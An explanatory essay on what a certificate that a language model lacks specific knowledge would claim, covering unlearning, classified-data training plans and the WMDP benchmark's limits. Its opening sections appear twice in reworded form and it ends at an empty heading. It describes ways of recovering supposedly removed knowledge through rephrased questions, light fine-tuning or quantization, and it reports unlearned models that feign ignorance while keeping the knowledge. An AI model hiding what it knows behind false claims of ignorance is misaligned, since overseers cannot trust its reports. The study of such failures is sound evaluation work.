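# Certifying that a neural network lacks specific knowledge: why no standard exists and what one would require

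## What would a certificate that a neural network lacks certain knowledge claim?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automatic process called training. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, acquire nearly all their abilities by training on huge collections of text. Some of what a network can learn is secret or dangerous, such as how to design nuclear weapons or make pathogens. A government or company that wants to release a network, or give it to staff without the right clearance, may therefore want a written assurance that it lacks specified knowledge. As of December 2026, no standards body has published rules for such a certificate, and researchers do not agree on what one should promise. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for removing knowledge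 from language models, lists both guaranteeing that a network has forgotten something and defining what it should forget as open problems.

### Why nobody can delete a fact from a network

Developers train a language model by giving it text broken into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and having it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm calculates the small change to each weight that would have slightly improved the predictions, then applies it. The process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Each document changes many weights slightly, and later documents change the same weights again. The resulting file has no index. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts the weights of a 70-billion-weight network at about 130 gigabytes per copy.

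In an invented example, a metals company makes an alloy called merrowite from seven parts copper, two parts nickel and one part tin, holds it at 800 degrees Celsius for six hours and then cools it in oil. Forty laboratory reports describing the recipe end up in a language model's training data by mistake. Searching the file of weights for "merrowite" would find nothing, because the file holds only numbers. The weights that help produce "seven parts copper" also help the network with other alloys, arithmetic and English grammar. Setting some of them to zero would damage those abilities, and the network might still be able to produce the recipe using the remaining weights.

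Some AI systems avoid the problem by keeping documents outside the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a separate library and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon* (German, 2026) describes companies that build such libraries for defense and intelligence agencies, so that a model can use a secret file without keeping it. With this arrangement, the metals company could have simply deleted the forty reports from the library, but it has no equivalent step once a network has been trained on them.

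Developers can fine-tune a finished network, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually to change its behavior at a fraction of the original cost. Most researchers use "unlearning" to mean changing a trained network to remove either the influence of chosen training data or some chosen knowledge. The data or facts to remove are called the forget set. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning intended to make the network worse at the forget set while keeping it good at everything else.

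The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, defines *machine unlearning* as a technique for "selectively removing the influences of specific training data points" from a trained model. The entry says the technique is used to remove unwanted capabilities or knowledge and to let users have their records taken out, and that efficient approximate versions may not require retraining the model from scratch. The definition is adequate as a description of research, but it treats removing data points as a way to remove knowledge, which does not always work. For example, if the influence of forty reports containing a recipe is removed, the network may still know the recipe because it may also have learned it from other documents.

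### Why the question has become practical

Until recently, governments that used language models on secret material mostly let the models read it without training on it. The Pentagon is now working to set up accredited data centers where a copy of a company's model would train on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which recounts reporting by MIT Technology Review in 2026. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would then become part of the model's weights. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. Officials plan to try the approach first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

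The most immediate risk of training a network on classified files may be that it reveals them to staff who aren't cleared to see them, rather than to the public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that people could get information above their clearance if the whole department uses one model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, gave the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. If the files are kept in separate libraries, an administrator can give that analyst only the ones on Iraq. Once a single network has been trained on all the files, the administrator has no comparable way to withhold some of them, and must either restrict the network to people cleared for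 everything in it or find grounds for believing that it will not reveal certain things.

Customers also change suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September 2026, after a dispute over contract terms. Such a move is manageable when the models have only processed secret documents as input. If the Pentagon had trained the models on those documents, it would also have had to decide what to do with the weights.

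The US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, each hold data that they cannot easily share, even with one another. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, from December 2025, describes a prototype called Chandler that the three built by federated learning. Each laboratory trained a copy of the network on its own computers with its own data. Software then averaged the updated weights into a single network and sent it back for the next round. The data stayed at each laboratory, and a memorandum of understanding allowed the laboratories to share the weights. Carlson, who presented the work for Sandia in August 2026, sums up the aim as "share the model without sharing the data". His slides list versions of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted since January 2024,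 and a smaller set of the laboratories' own data, including about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

Neither Carlson nor the Lab News article describes any of this training data as classified. But Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in a program of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting capability "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Some of the groundwork exists. In August, NNSA (2025) announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer attached to a classified network. In December, NNSA (2025) asked industry for ideas on developing AI in classified settings and preparing data for training. In June, NNSA (2026) opened its first enterprise-wide cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that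 includes nuclear weapons design information. It said the cloud would house its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

Chandler already depends on an informal version of the assurance a certificate would give. Moving weights between laboratories protects the data only if nobody can recover the data from the weights. According to the Lab News article, the researchers plan further work to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". It is hard to say how much a network can understand of a document without being able to reveal its contents, and the answer depends on what exactly the laboratories want to rule out.

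### Influence, disclosure and recovery

People tend to use the same name for three different claims. An influence claim is that the network is as it would be had it never been trained on the forget set. A disclosure claim is that the network does not output the specified knowledge when queried. A recovery claim is that nobody with stated access and resources can extract the specified knowledge by any means, including altering the network.

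*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines the influence claim precisely. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the rest of D. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the documents, so training on R many times would produce a distribution of slightly different networks. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, is at most some tolerance τ. The measure may compare the networks' weights or only their behavior. In either case, the comparison is with a reference model, a network trained in the same way but never on F.

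An influence claim therefore concerns a difference between two networks, and the difference can be small even when the knowledge is plainly there. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, show this with a measure that goes back to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For a single training example, it is

P(correct answer | trained with the example) − P(correct answer | trained without it).

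Suppose a network trained on forty merrowite reports gives the right recipe 95 percent of the time. A network trained without one of those reports gives it 93 percent of the time, because the other thirty-nine contain the same figures. The report's influence on the answer is two percentage points. Removing that influence perfectly would leave a network that still gives the right recipe 93 percent of the time.

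The same thing can happen when all forty reports are removed. If the company retrains the network from scratch without them, the influence claim is true by construction. But suppose a trade magazine that printed the recipe is still in the training data, and anyone who asks about merrowite gets the correct proportions. The disclosure claim is then false, and so is any recovery claim that allows the attacker to ask questions. Even without the magazine, the network might work out the recipe from published data on similar alloys, since training is meant to make it generalize beyond its examples. Yoon and colleagues accept this outcome. They argue that a correctly unlearned network should be able to answer if the information is present in data the developer was entitled to use, and that an owner who wants it not to answer regardless is asking for something different.

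Retraining is expensive, so the company might instead fine-tune the original network to reply that it has no information on merrowite. The disclosure claim then holds for the questions customers are likely to ask, but the influence of the forty reports remains in the weights. Yoon and colleagues list published experiments in which supposedly forgotten material came back after testers rephrased a question, changed its language or fine-tuned the network slightly. In some cases it came back after quantization, a routine step that rounds the weights to save memory. If the merrowite network behaves the same way, a rival who obtains the weights can recover the recipe.

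The recovery claim can also hold while the influence claim fails. Suppose an unlearning method damages the recipe so thoroughly that no realistic attacker could reconstruct it. The network may also have learned something more general from the forty reports, perhaps a better way of predicting how heat treatment hardens a metal, and that skill may survive. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability. Their example is a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. It can refuse to reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. An influence claim requires removing that improvement too, to the extent that the reference model lacks it.

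Given these cases, only one inference between the claims is reliable: if a recovery claim covers attackers who can send queries, the disclosure claim holds for the same queries.

### Is it enough that the network does not answer?

Under the heading "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?", Yoon and colleagues say that non-disclosure is valuable, and often sufficient, when the aim is only to control what users see. They object to stopping there for two reasons. A network that doesn't answer a fixed family of questions may still reveal the information when someone asks different ones. It can also decline every question about the forget set while keeping a capability it gained from that data.

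The objections are sound, but how much each one matters depends on who owns the network. A company that offers a network only through its own website, with limits on use and a log of every query, might reasonably settle for a disclosure claim. That claim is not enough for a government that publishes the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them. For a weapons secret, the derived-capability objection seems to me too broad. A general gain in skill at metallurgy or physics is a concern only if it helps someone reconstruct the secret, and a well-drafted recovery claim already covers that case. Influence claims fit privacy and copyright better, because the complaint there is that a developer used the data at all.

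## What would a certificate that a neural network lacks certain knowledge claim?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic process called training sets these numbers. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, acquire nearly all their abilities by training on huge collections of text. A network can also learn secret or dangerous information, such as the design of nuclear weapons or methods for making pathogens. A government or company that wants to release a network, or give it to staff without the right clearance, may therefore want a certificate stating that the network lacks specified knowledge. As of December 2026, no standards body has published rules for such a certificate, and researchers do not agree on what it should claim. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods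 for removing knowledge from language models, lists among the open problems how to guarantee that a network has forgotten something and how to define what it should forget.

### Why nobody can delete a fact from a network

To train a language model, developers give it text broken into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have made the predictions slightly better and applies it, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Each document slightly changes many weights, and later documents change the same weights again. The resulting file has no index. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts the weights of a 70-billion-weight network at about 130 gigabytes per copy.

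Suppose a metals company makes an alloy called merrowite from seven parts copper, two parts nickel and one part tin, which it holds at 800 degrees Celsius for six hours and then cools in oil. Forty laboratory reports describing the recipe end up in a language model's training data by mistake. Searching the model's weights for "merrowite" would find nothing, because the weights are only numbers. The weights that help produce "seven parts copper" also help the network with other alloys, arithmetic and English grammar. Setting some of them to zero would damage those abilities, and the network might still be able to produce the recipe with the remaining weights.

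Some AI systems avoid the problem by keeping documents outside the network. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a separate library and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon* (German, 2026) describes companies that build such libraries for defense and intelligence agencies, so that a model can use a secret file without retaining it. If the metals company had used this arrangement, it could have solved its problem by deleting the forty reports from the library, but it has no equivalent step once the reports have been used in training.

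Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually to change its behavior at a fraction of the original cost. Most researchers use "unlearning" to mean changing a trained network to remove either the influence of chosen training data or some chosen knowledge. The data or facts to remove are called the forget set. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning intended to make the network worse on the forget set while keeping it good at everything else.

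The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, describes *machine unlearning* as a technique for "selectively removing the influences of specific training data points" from a trained model. The entry gives two purposes, which are to remove unwanted capabilities or knowledge and to let users request the removal of their records. It adds that efficient approximate techniques may not require retraining the model from scratch. The definition is adequate as a description of research, but it treats removing data points as a way to remove knowledge, which does not always work. If the influence of forty reports containing a recipe is removed, the network may still have learned the recipe from other documents.

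### Why the question has become practical

The US military already lets language models read classified documents, and it now wants to train them on such material. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarizes 2026 reporting by MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon is working to set up accredited data centers where copies of companies' models would train on classified data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would then become part of the weights. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials plan to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

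The more immediate risk may be disclosure within the department rather than to the public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that people could get information above their clearance if the whole department uses one model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, gave the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. An administrator can give that analyst only the Iraq files if the files are kept in separate libraries, but if a single network is trained on all of them, the administrator must either restrict it to people with clearance for everything in it or find grounds for believing that it will not reveal certain information.

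Customers also change suppliers. The Pentagon began moving its classified AI workloads off Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and a senior official estimated that the move was about 90 percent complete by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such a move is manageable when a model has only processed secret documents as input. If the Pentagon had trained the models on those documents, it would also have had to decide what to do with the weights.

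The US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, each hold data that they cannot easily share. *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News, December 2025) describes Chandler, a prototype that the three built by federated learning. Each laboratory trained a copy of the network on its own computers with its own data. Software then exchanged the updated weights, averaged them into a single network and sent the result back for the next round. The data stayed at each laboratory, and a memorandum of understanding allowed the laboratories to exchange the weights. Carlson, who presented the work for Sandia in August 2026, says the aim is to "share the model without sharing the data". His slides list versions of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted since January 2024, and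 a smaller set of the laboratories' own data, including about 150 million tokens at Sandia.

Neither Carlson nor the Lab News article describes any of this training data as classified, but the plans point toward training on classified data. Si Hammond directs advanced computing in a program of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. He told Sandia Lab News that NNSA will need a lasting capability "to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Some of the groundwork exists. In August 2025, NNSA announced that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a supercomputer attached to a classified network (NNSA, 2025). In December, it asked industry for ideas on developing AI in classified settings and preparing training data (NNSA, 2025). In June 2026, it launched its first enterprise-wide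 cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes nuclear weapons design information (NNSA, 2026). The cloud will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

Chandler already depends on an informal version of the assurance a certificate would give. Moving weights between laboratories protects the data only if nobody can recover the data from the weights. The Lab News article ends with plans for further research to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". Whether that is achievable depends on what the laboratories want to rule out.

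### Influence, disclosure and recovery

A certificate that a neural network lacks certain knowledge could make any of three claims, which tend to go by the same name. An influence claim is that the network is as it would be if its developers had never trained it on the forget set, the data whose influence is to be removed. A disclosure claim is that the network does not output the specified knowledge when queried. A recovery claim is that nobody with stated access and resources can extract that knowledge from the network, even by altering it if their access allows.

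Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, define the influence claim precisely. Let F be the forget set and R the rest of the training data. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the documents, so training on R many times would produce a distribution of slightly different networks. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, is at most a tolerance τ. The measure may compare the networks' weights or only their behavior. In either case, the standard of comparison is a reference model, a network trained in the same way but never on F.

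An influence claim therefore concerns a difference between networks, and the difference can be small even when the knowledge is plainly there. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make the point with a measure that they take from earlier work on memorization. For a single training example, it is

P(correct answer | trained with the example) − P(correct answer | trained without it).

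Suppose a network trained on all forty merrowite reports gives the right recipe 95 percent of the time, and a network trained without one of those reports gives it 93 percent of the time, because the other thirty-nine contain the same figures. The omitted report's influence on the answer is 0.02. Removing that influence perfectly would leave a network that still gives the right recipe 93 percent of the time.

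Now suppose the company pays to have the network retrained from scratch without any of the forty reports. The influence claim is then true by construction. But the training data still includes a trade magazine that printed the recipe, so anyone who asks about merrowite gets the correct proportions. The disclosure claim is therefore false, as is any recovery claim that allows the attacker to ask questions. Even without the magazine, the network might work out the recipe from published data on similar alloys, since training is meant to make it generalize beyond its examples. Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned network should be able to answer if the information is present in data the developer had the right to use. In their view, an owner who still wants the network to withhold it is asking for something other than unlearning.

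Retraining is expensive, so the company might instead fine-tune the original network to reply that it has no information on merrowite. Customers who ask then learn nothing about it, and the disclosure claim holds for the questions they are likely to ask. But the influence of the forty reports remains in the weights. Yoon and colleagues point to experiments in which supposedly forgotten material came back after testers rephrased a question, changed its language or fine-tuned the network slightly. It can also come back after quantization, a routine step that rounds the weights so that they take up less memory. If the merrowite network behaves the same way, a rival who obtains the weights can recover the recipe.

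The recovery claim can also hold while the influence claim fails. An unlearning method might damage the recipe so thoroughly that no realistic attacker could reconstruct it, but leave a more general skill that the network learned from the forty reports, perhaps a better way of predicting how heat treatment hardens a metal. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability. Their example is a model whose developer trained it, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. It can refuse to reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. An influence claim requires removing that improvement too, to the extent that the reference model lacks it.

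Given these cases, only one link between the claims is dependable. If a recovery claim covers attackers who can send queries, the disclosure claim also holds for those queries, up to the risk the recovery claim allows.

### Is it enough that the network does not answer?

Yoon and colleagues write that non-disclosure is valuable and often sufficient when the aim is only to control what users see. They give two reasons for not relying on it otherwise. A network that withholds information when asked a fixed set of questions may still reveal it when asked different ones. A network can also decline every question about the forget set while keeping a capability it gained from that data.

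Both objections are sound, but how much they matter depends on the network's owner. A company that offers a network only through its own website, with limits on use and a log of every query, might reasonably settle for a disclosure claim. A government that publishes the weights cannot, since anyone can then fine-tune them. The objection about derived capabilities looks too broad for a weapons secret. A general gain in skill at metallurgy or physics is a concern mainly if it helps someone reconstruct the secret, and a well-drafted recovery claim already covers that. Influence claims fit privacy and copyright better, where the complaint is that a developer used the data at all.

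Two papers from the same year define "unlearning" differently. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for claims about removing the influence of given training examples, and use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for everything else. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing that influence "untraining". They use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, so that the network does no better on it than one that never saw any instance of it. A statement that a developer has "unlearned merrowite" could therefore mean either. Yoon and colleagues would accept the broader use of the word if it came with an explicit guarantee and a baseline each time. In a certificate, it would be safer to leave the word out and state the specific claim.

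### The parts of a certificate

The statement that a network lacks the recipe for merrowite is too vague to test until the issuer specifies seven things. The table specifies them for a recovery claim, using invented figures.

| Part | Entry for the alloy network |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | One file, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint |
| Knowledge specification | The proportions of the three metals to within 5 percent, the temperature to within 20 degrees, the time to within an hour, and the cooling liquid |
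| Access level | The attacker holds the weights and may change them |
| Attack budget | 10,000 queries, $50,000 of computing, public texts on metallurgy but no company documents, three months, two specialists |
| Tolerated risk | At most a 1 in 100 chance that such an attacker obtains the full recipe |
| Confidence | 95 percent |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until someone publishes a stronger method of extraction |

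The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. It matters because fine-tuning, quantizing or averaging a network produces new weights, and the old evidence may not apply to them. An agency that retrains consistently, as Hammond wants NNSA to do, would need new evidence each time. Filters that block certain questions or answers do not count toward such a certificate, because they are separate from the weights and anyone who copies the file can run it without them.

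The knowledge specification is hard to write. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. With merrowite, the issuer has to decide whether the right metals in the wrong proportions count as the recipe, and whether a strong hint does. A list of documents can't replace the specification, because someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song or book may not know which passages, quotations or near-copies in a trillion-token corpus support that behavior, as Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) observe in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. When they assembled forget sets by automated search, the results varied widely between models and unlearning methods, and the methods did not suppress the target selectively. The specification also has to contain the true answer, because a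 network that has lost the recipe may invent a plausible one, and only a tester who has the real figures can tell the difference. The specification for a classified secret would therefore be classified too.

Access level means whether a tester or attacker may send queries, read the network's internal activity, or change its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) links access level to how deep the forgetting goes. The shallowest forgetting only stops the network from producing the material under ordinary prompting, which holds against outsiders who can only send standard queries. Intermediate forgetting weakens the internal traces of the material but does not remove them. True forgetting would hold against every class of attacker, including those with full access to the weights, but according to the survey, achieving it remains an open challenge.

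A recovery claim against an attacker who can change the weights is false for every capable network unless it specifies an attack budget. An attacker who already has the recipe can fine-tune any such network to recite it, and one with unlimited guesses will eventually find the right proportions. The issuer wants to exclude an attacker who gets more from this network than from one never trained on the forget set, so this claim also needs a reference model. Yoon and colleagues recommend the same comparison for recovery tests. Where full retraining is not feasible, they suggest stated substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before training on the forget set. If the secrets were added only in later training, as under the Pentagon's plan, the original commercial model could be the reference. But an owner satisfied with the original could release that instead, so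 the certificate is worth the trouble only when the later training added something the owner wants to pass on.

Tolerated risk is the highest chance the issuer will accept that an attack within the budget succeeds. It is easy to confuse with confidence, which describes the strength of the evidence. At 95 percent confidence, the testing procedure would wrongly pass a network that exceeds the tolerated risk at most one time in twenty. The two are independent, so an issuer can tolerate a high risk and have strong evidence that the network meets that limit, or claim a very low risk with little evidence.

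The certificate includes a period of validity because the weights stay the same while attackers improve. Each year the same money buys more computing, and researchers publish new methods of extraction. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, recommends that researchers report how long after the change they kept checking (the observation horizon) and any routes to the knowledge that they left unresolved. When the certificate expires, a company that serves the network from its own computers can withdraw it, but a government that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, so it would have to choose a budget that covers attackers many years ahead.

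## What do tests of hazardous-knowledge removal measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually report the result of unlearning as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that software can give to any network and grade automatically. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one for dangerous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), along with an unlearning method. The models tested in that paper are now old, but the benchmark remains in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both evaluate newer methods with it, and both still use Zephyr-7B, a small model from the original experiments.

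### How WMDP works

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, after working out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the network gives the highest probability as its choice, rather than having the network write an answer.

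A public list of real weapons questions with answers would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as an earlier step toward it or one component of it. They dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team assess the whole set against US export-control rules.

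The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes a network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. The authors chose one layer and fine-tuned the network on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, they pushed the layer's activity toward a fixed random target. On ordinary text, for which they used Wikipedia articles, they held the activity close to what it had been. Fine-tuning minimizes

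average over hazardous text of ‖h_new − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h_new − h_old‖²

where h_old and h_new are the layer's activity before and after the change, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to leaving ordinary text alone. Later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal from any hazardous passage and can do little with it.

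Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
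| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Newer methods do still better on larger models. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) cut the cybersecurity score of Llama-3-70B from 53.0 to 27.6 percent while lowering its MMLU score by only 0.2 points. But even a score near 25 percent is not enough for a certificate, because it supports only a narrow disclosure claim, that the network did not pick the right letters when asked these questions in this format.

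### Do the questions stand in for the real secrets?

The best argument that these tests measure more than the loss of answers to published questions comes from 122 biosecurity questions that Li and colleagues withheld because they contained sensitive information. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU. Neither set was used as training data for the unlearning, so its effect was not limited to the published questions.

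This is real evidence, but it covers one model, one unlearning method and one field, and the withheld questions came from the same project in the same format. It also measures only average accuracy, whereas a knowledge specification names particular facts. A network that gets 31 percent of the withheld questions right could still have the few facts that matter most. For the merrowite alloy, a network could have a low average over a hundred metallurgy questions and still give the proportions, temperature and cooling liquid correctly.

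The list is also incomplete. WMDP has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, and it omits areas of biology judged too sensitive to name in public. The WMDP paper argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that conclusion extrapolates from the published topics to the omitted ones.

Because the questions are public, developers can also tune their methods to them without meaning to cheat. Researchers commonly try many settings and keep the one that lowers the WMDP score most and the MMLU score least. The hazardous biology texts that Li and colleagues used for RMU included the papers that the question writers had worked from. A certifier would do better to write new questions and keep them secret, as Li and colleagues did with their 122.

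However, the texts and questions match less well than that suggests. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers with the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. At least one long word from the answer appeared in those texts for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A substantial share of the questions therefore depends on knowledge that a model learned from other sources. A developer could remove the influence of every supplied text and the model could still score high, as with merrowite and the trade magazine.

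### Choosing an answer and producing one

A network can do well on multiple-choice questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time. The researchers gave Gemma-2b-it, a small model, each question with its options in all 24 possible orders, and it answered 172 questions correctly in every order. It still answered 39 of those correctly in every order when it was shown only the options.

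*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, ran a similar check with three models. For 405 of the 1,273 biology questions (31.8 percent), all three models chose the right answer after seeing only the options. The study kept the other 868 questions as a stricter test. But a model that can work out the missing question from the options may still be using real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore also has models guess the question, and counts an item as flawed only if they choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

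These shortcuts make 25 percent a poor target. A program that always picks the longest option would score 42 percent. A network trained on no hazardous biology, but otherwise good at tests, would probably also score well above 25. If unlearning lowers a network's score to 25 percent, it has probably disrupted how the network handles such questions, whatever facts it also removed.

WMDP records only which lettered answer a model chooses, so it gives no evidence of whether the model can write out the procedure an attacker wants. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Conversely, a low-scoring model might be able to write down something it failed to pick from a list.

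### Wrong answers from a network that still knows

A network can answer badly for reasons other than ignorance. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined nine unlearning methods from three families. Some train the network to reply that it doesn't know, some scramble its internal activity, as RMU does, and the rest use variants of gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the forget set less probable. Under the paper's standards, an unlearned network should admit its ignorance and stick to that answer, while staying accurate and candid about everything else. None of the nine methods met these standards.

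Gu and colleagues tested a network that had been trained to refuse. Its answer to an open question was often that it did not know, but it kept much of its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions. They call this masked knowledge. A tester who used only open questions would have recorded the removal as a success.

To find out whether refusals last, they asked a follow-up after each one and computed

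stability = questions refused in both rounds ÷ questions refused in the first round.

They multiplied this by the first-round refusal rate to get the share of all questions that a network refused twice. The follow-up is mild, and an ordinary user might type it, so a network that complies after it is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker.

They also added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. Some networks unlearned by gradient ascent chose it very often because they favored its position on the list, regardless of the text there. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell toward chance, so the high rate was not evidence of ignorance. The researchers also replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. A network that had been choosing the option for its meaning should then have stopped choosing it.

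Two unlearned networks responded differently to an open-ended question about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The one unlearned with RMU made up a description of the drug, and the one unlearned with a form of gradient ascent repeated meaningless symbols. A test that checks only for the right answer would count both replies as forgetting. But the made-up description could mislead a user, and neither reply shows whether the facts are still in the weights.

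### Damage to neighboring knowledge

A precise unlearning method should leave safe knowledge of the same subject intact. RMU failed to do this in its original tests, where it reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 52.4 to 25.9 percent on MMLU's virology questions and from 65 to 45 percent on its computer security questions. The model's overall MMLU score fell by only one point because those subjects make up so little of the test.

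Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya built a harder version of WMDP around this problem in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026). They had GPT-5.2 sort the hazardous questions in each field into 25 categories and write four safe questions per category at a similar technical level, which produced 100 "boundary" questions each for biology and cybersecurity. They then tested five unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B.

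Scores fell much more on the boundary questions than on MMLU. After RMU, Zephyr-7B lost about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's school and college biology questions, but its score on the biology boundary questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. After Erasure of Language Memory, another removal method, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 97 to 38 percent on the cybersecurity boundary questions and by about six points on MMLU.

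The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B answered all 100 biology questions correctly but scored only 75 percent on MMLU's school and college biology, so the new questions are probably easier than intended. Their easiness doesn't explain the losses after unlearning, which are too large to be sampling error in a set of 100 and occurred on questions the networks could answer before.

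This damage also weakens the evidence that a method removed the hazardous knowledge. Suppose the metals company makes its network unlearn merrowite, and the network can no longer answer questions about bronze or brass. Its failure on merrowite may mean only that it has trouble with any question about copper alloys, and it may still contain the recipe. Failure on merrowite is better evidence of a specific change if the network still does well on bronze.

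Shkabrii and colleagues tested this kind of precision under tighter control. They taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the majors. They assigned occupations and majors independently, so that neither could be inferred from the other. RMU reduced accuracy on occupations to near chance, but it also reduced accuracy on majors from 99 to 19 percent, where chance is 12.5 percent. Their own method, which weakens the statistical link between a network's internal activity and the next token in the data to be forgotten, kept accuracy on majors at 97 percent. The damage to other knowledge therefore depends on the method, at least for simple, separable facts like these.

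### What would a network that never learned it score?

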